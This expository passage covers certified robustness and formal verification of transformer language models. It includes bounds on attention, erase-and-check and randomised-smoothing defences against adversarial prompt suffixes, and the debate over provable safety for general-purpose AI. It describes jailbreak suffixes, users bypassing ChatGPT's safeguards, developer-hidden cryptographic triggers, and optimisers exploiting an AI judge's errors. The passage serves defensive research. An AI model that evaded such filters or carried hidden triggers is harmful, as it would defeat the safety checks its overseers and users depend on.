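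A certified lower bound needs every estimate to be accurate simultaneously. By a standard inequality, estimating q to within 0.05 for all 1,000 prompts, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,100 answers per prompt, or 2.1 million in total. An error of 0.05 is still too large for a limit of 2%, and reducing it to 0.005 would take 100 times as many answers.

When there are millions of answers to check, the tester may use another AI model to judge which are harmful. The search then minimises the judge's score, so it will find prompts whose answers are wrongly flagged as well as prompts whose answers are harmful. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 gets a harmful answer and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. Even in a random sample, about 91% of the flagged answers would be false alarms, and an optimiser that exploits the judge's errors could raise this share.

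A person can check the flagged answers, so false alarms mainly take time. Missed failures are more serious for a guarantee. If the judge consistently fails to flag one type of harmful answer, even a complete search would prove only that no input produces an answer the judge flags.

Judges often give whole-number scores, so the objective has flat stretches and jumps. A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, and the search gets no guidance on flat stretches. A tester could use a smoother score instead, as Wang and colleagues did for driving systems, but any guarantee would then apply to that score, not to the judge's.

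### Transformers that programs have certified

In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) say that transformer verification is still at "a very early stage". They tested text classifiers with up to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model.

Their method gives better bounds on the products in attention. Suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1. Two planes that never go below the product xy are

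1 + x − y and 1 − x + y

At x = 1 and y = −1, the product xy is −1, the first plane gives 3, and the second gives −1. At x = −1 and y = 1, the product is again −1, but the first plane gives −1 and the second gives 3. Any weighted average of the two planes is also a valid bound, so the program adjusts the weights by gradient steps until it proves the property or runs out of time. For the deepest classifiers, this method certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could.

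Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the most likely next token from a whole GPT-2 small stays the same when every number in the input vectors can change by up to 0.002. They approximated all the earlier layers with a single linear function and added an allowance for the error, to avoid bounding each layer in turn.

| Study | Model | Allowed change | Result |
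|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Classifiers with up to 6 layers and vectors of 512 numbers; TinyBERT, 4 layers | The vector of one word moves | Certified radius up to 3.6 times that of an earlier method, and about 2.7 times for TinyBERT |
| Ataei | GPT-2 small, one head at a time | Every token's vector moves by up to 0.2% of its length | Bound within 10% of the output's range for every head and text tested |
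| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, whole model | Every input number moves by up to 0.002 | Next token unchanged for 45 of 50 inputs among the top 20 candidates, and for 20 of 50 among all tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 medium, 355 million weights, attention in the second layer | Every input number moves by up to 0.0005 | The most attended token stays the same in 41% of cases |

The whole-model result is not a full proof, because Zhang and colleagues estimate the error allowance from random samples and double it. On a four-layer test network, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of a provable bound, so doubling it gives no certainty. They found no counterexample to a certificate in 450 tests, which is encouraging. Estimating K from observed slopes also gives no certainty.

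Their results for the first layer's attention do not use this estimate. At a limit of 0.001, they certified that the most attended token stays the same in 70.2% of cases, while attacks left it unchanged in at most 72.7%. In the second layer, the figures were 47.9% and 78.1%, so one more layer widened the uncertain range between them from 2.5 to about 30 percentage points. The second-layer test took about 22 seconds per sample on GPT-2 small but 2,700 on GPT-2 medium, which has fewer than three times as many weights.

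The certified regions are also too small to include any text other than the original prompt, which a tester could check with a single query. Zhang and colleagues calculate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token. Liu and colleagues say that certified robustness can ease concern about attacks that swap a word for a synonym, but this is true only if the radius reaches the synonym's vector.

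These certificates are still useful for studying how a model works. Earlier researchers had inspected single inputs and identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that both appear to detect repeated words. For changes of 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues proved that one head kept its most attended token on all 60 test sentences, but they could prove this for the other head on only one.

The 2026 paper *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* covers models up to Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.2 billion weights. It works on one layer at a time, within a region fitted to each sentence. It reports a median time of about 1.4 minutes per layer. At that rate, 16 layers would take about 22 minutes. The results for separate layers guarantee something about the whole model only if each layer's output region fits inside the region assumed for the next layer.

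Compact proofs instead use an explanation of how the network works. Gross and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhang and colleagues, studied a small transformer trained to output the largest of K numbers. If K were 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, a program could try all of the roughly 17 million inputs. A compact proof aims to bound the model's performance with much less computation. But a person or program must first find the explanation, which is a far larger task for a general-purpose language model.

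### Certificates for restricted changes to a prompt

A defence can cover a much larger set of prompts if it assumes limits on what the attacker can change. Erase-and-check, from 2023, uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt to disguise it. The defence removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs the filter on every version. One of these versions is the original prompt, so the defence is certain to catch the attack if the filter labels that prompt as harmful.

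Checking a prompt with 0 to 20 tokens removed from its end takes 21 filter runs and covers all 10^100 possible 20-token endings. If the attacker could insert the 20 tokens anywhere, making a 100-token prompt, the defence would have to try about 5 × 10^20 ways of removing them. More checks also cause more false alarms. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The certificate covers only harmful prompts that the filter already recognises, and does not show that the language model's answers are safe.

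Randomised smoothing can check for some changes to a prompt with less computation. In a simple version, the defence makes many copies of the prompt, deletes each token in each copy with probability 75%, and runs a filter on the results. If an attacker adds four tokens, all four are deleted in 0.75^4, or 32%, of the copies. If the filter flags 90% of the copies of the original prompt, it must therefore flag at least 28% of the copies of the altered one, whatever the four tokens are. A rule that rejects prompts when the filter flags more than 20% of copies will catch this attack, apart from sampling error.

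*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) tested smoothing on harmful requests with added endings. The average certified radii were 6.57 and 6.41 for two methods that change tokens, and 5.26 for SmoothLLM, which changes characters. These radii are small compared with a 20-token ending. The certificate for a real detector also requires its decisions to be consistent with those of an ideal detector.

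SmoothLLM relies on a different idea, that the prompt endings found by known attacks are fragile. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), changing 10% of the characters in such an ending could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM therefore makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's answers.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) turns this observation into a probability by assuming that changing at least k characters of the ending makes the attack fail with probability at least 1 − ε. If each altered copy defeats the attack with probability 80%, a majority of 11 copies does so with probability 98.8%. The assumption is based on known attacks, and an attacker who looks for endings that survive random changes could violate it. The analysis also excludes attackers who adapt to the defence's altered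 copies.

The repeated runs that smoothing needs are expensive with a large language model, as *CluCERT* (2025) notes.

### The dispute over guarantees for general-purpose AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing is not enough for powerful AI systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safety measures within a day of its release. A developer could also hide a trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. They compare AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s, before better engineering theory reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

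Their proposal has two features that could help with scale. First, a guarantee may apply to a whole system, including hardware and ordinary software, rather than to the network alone. Suppose a huge network controls a robot arm, and a short program reduces any commanded speed above 0.5 metres per second to that limit. Proving that the arm never receives a faster command requires analysing only the short program. The proof holds for every possible network, so the number of weights does not matter.

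Dalrymple and colleagues also hope that AI will automate much of the work of finding proofs. This could help even if nobody trusts the AI, because a small, separate program can check a finished proof. But automation would not remove the worst-case limits. Proving that a ReLU network has no counterexample belongs to a class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no short proofs in general, so even a more capable prover could face proofs too long to write down. If a model does have a counterexample, no proof of safety exists. The approach therefore depends on trained networks having enough structure for short proofs, or on developers building networks that do.

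The main objection is that nobody has written down the statement to be proved for general-purpose AI. "Do not cause harm" is much harder to write as a formula than a speed limit. Whether a chatbot's answer causes harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, so a proof would need a mathematical model of those people and their surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues require this world model to cover all of the system's future effects that matter to the specification. If the model leaves out how harm actually occurs, the system could be dangerous even if the proof is correct.

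They accept that harm and causation are hard to define formally. They reply that theoretical definitions exist, that developers can write narrower ones for particular uses, and that a verifier can work with several specifications at once or with a probability distribution over them. Where the world model is uncertain, it should allow for more outcomes than can really happen. This is convincing for a robot arm or a power plant, but for a chatbot, allowing for every possible reader would probably make almost any useful answer count as unsafe.

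The certificates for transformers from 2025 and 2026 do not resolve this objection. They improve the verifier, but their specifications concern an attention weight, a next token or a filter's decision. They do suggest that better bounds are possible, since CROWN's are typically off by more than a factor of 100. Ataei suggests also training models to be easier to certify, by penalising the quantity that controls the error in the bounds. It is not yet known how much this would reduce accuracy.
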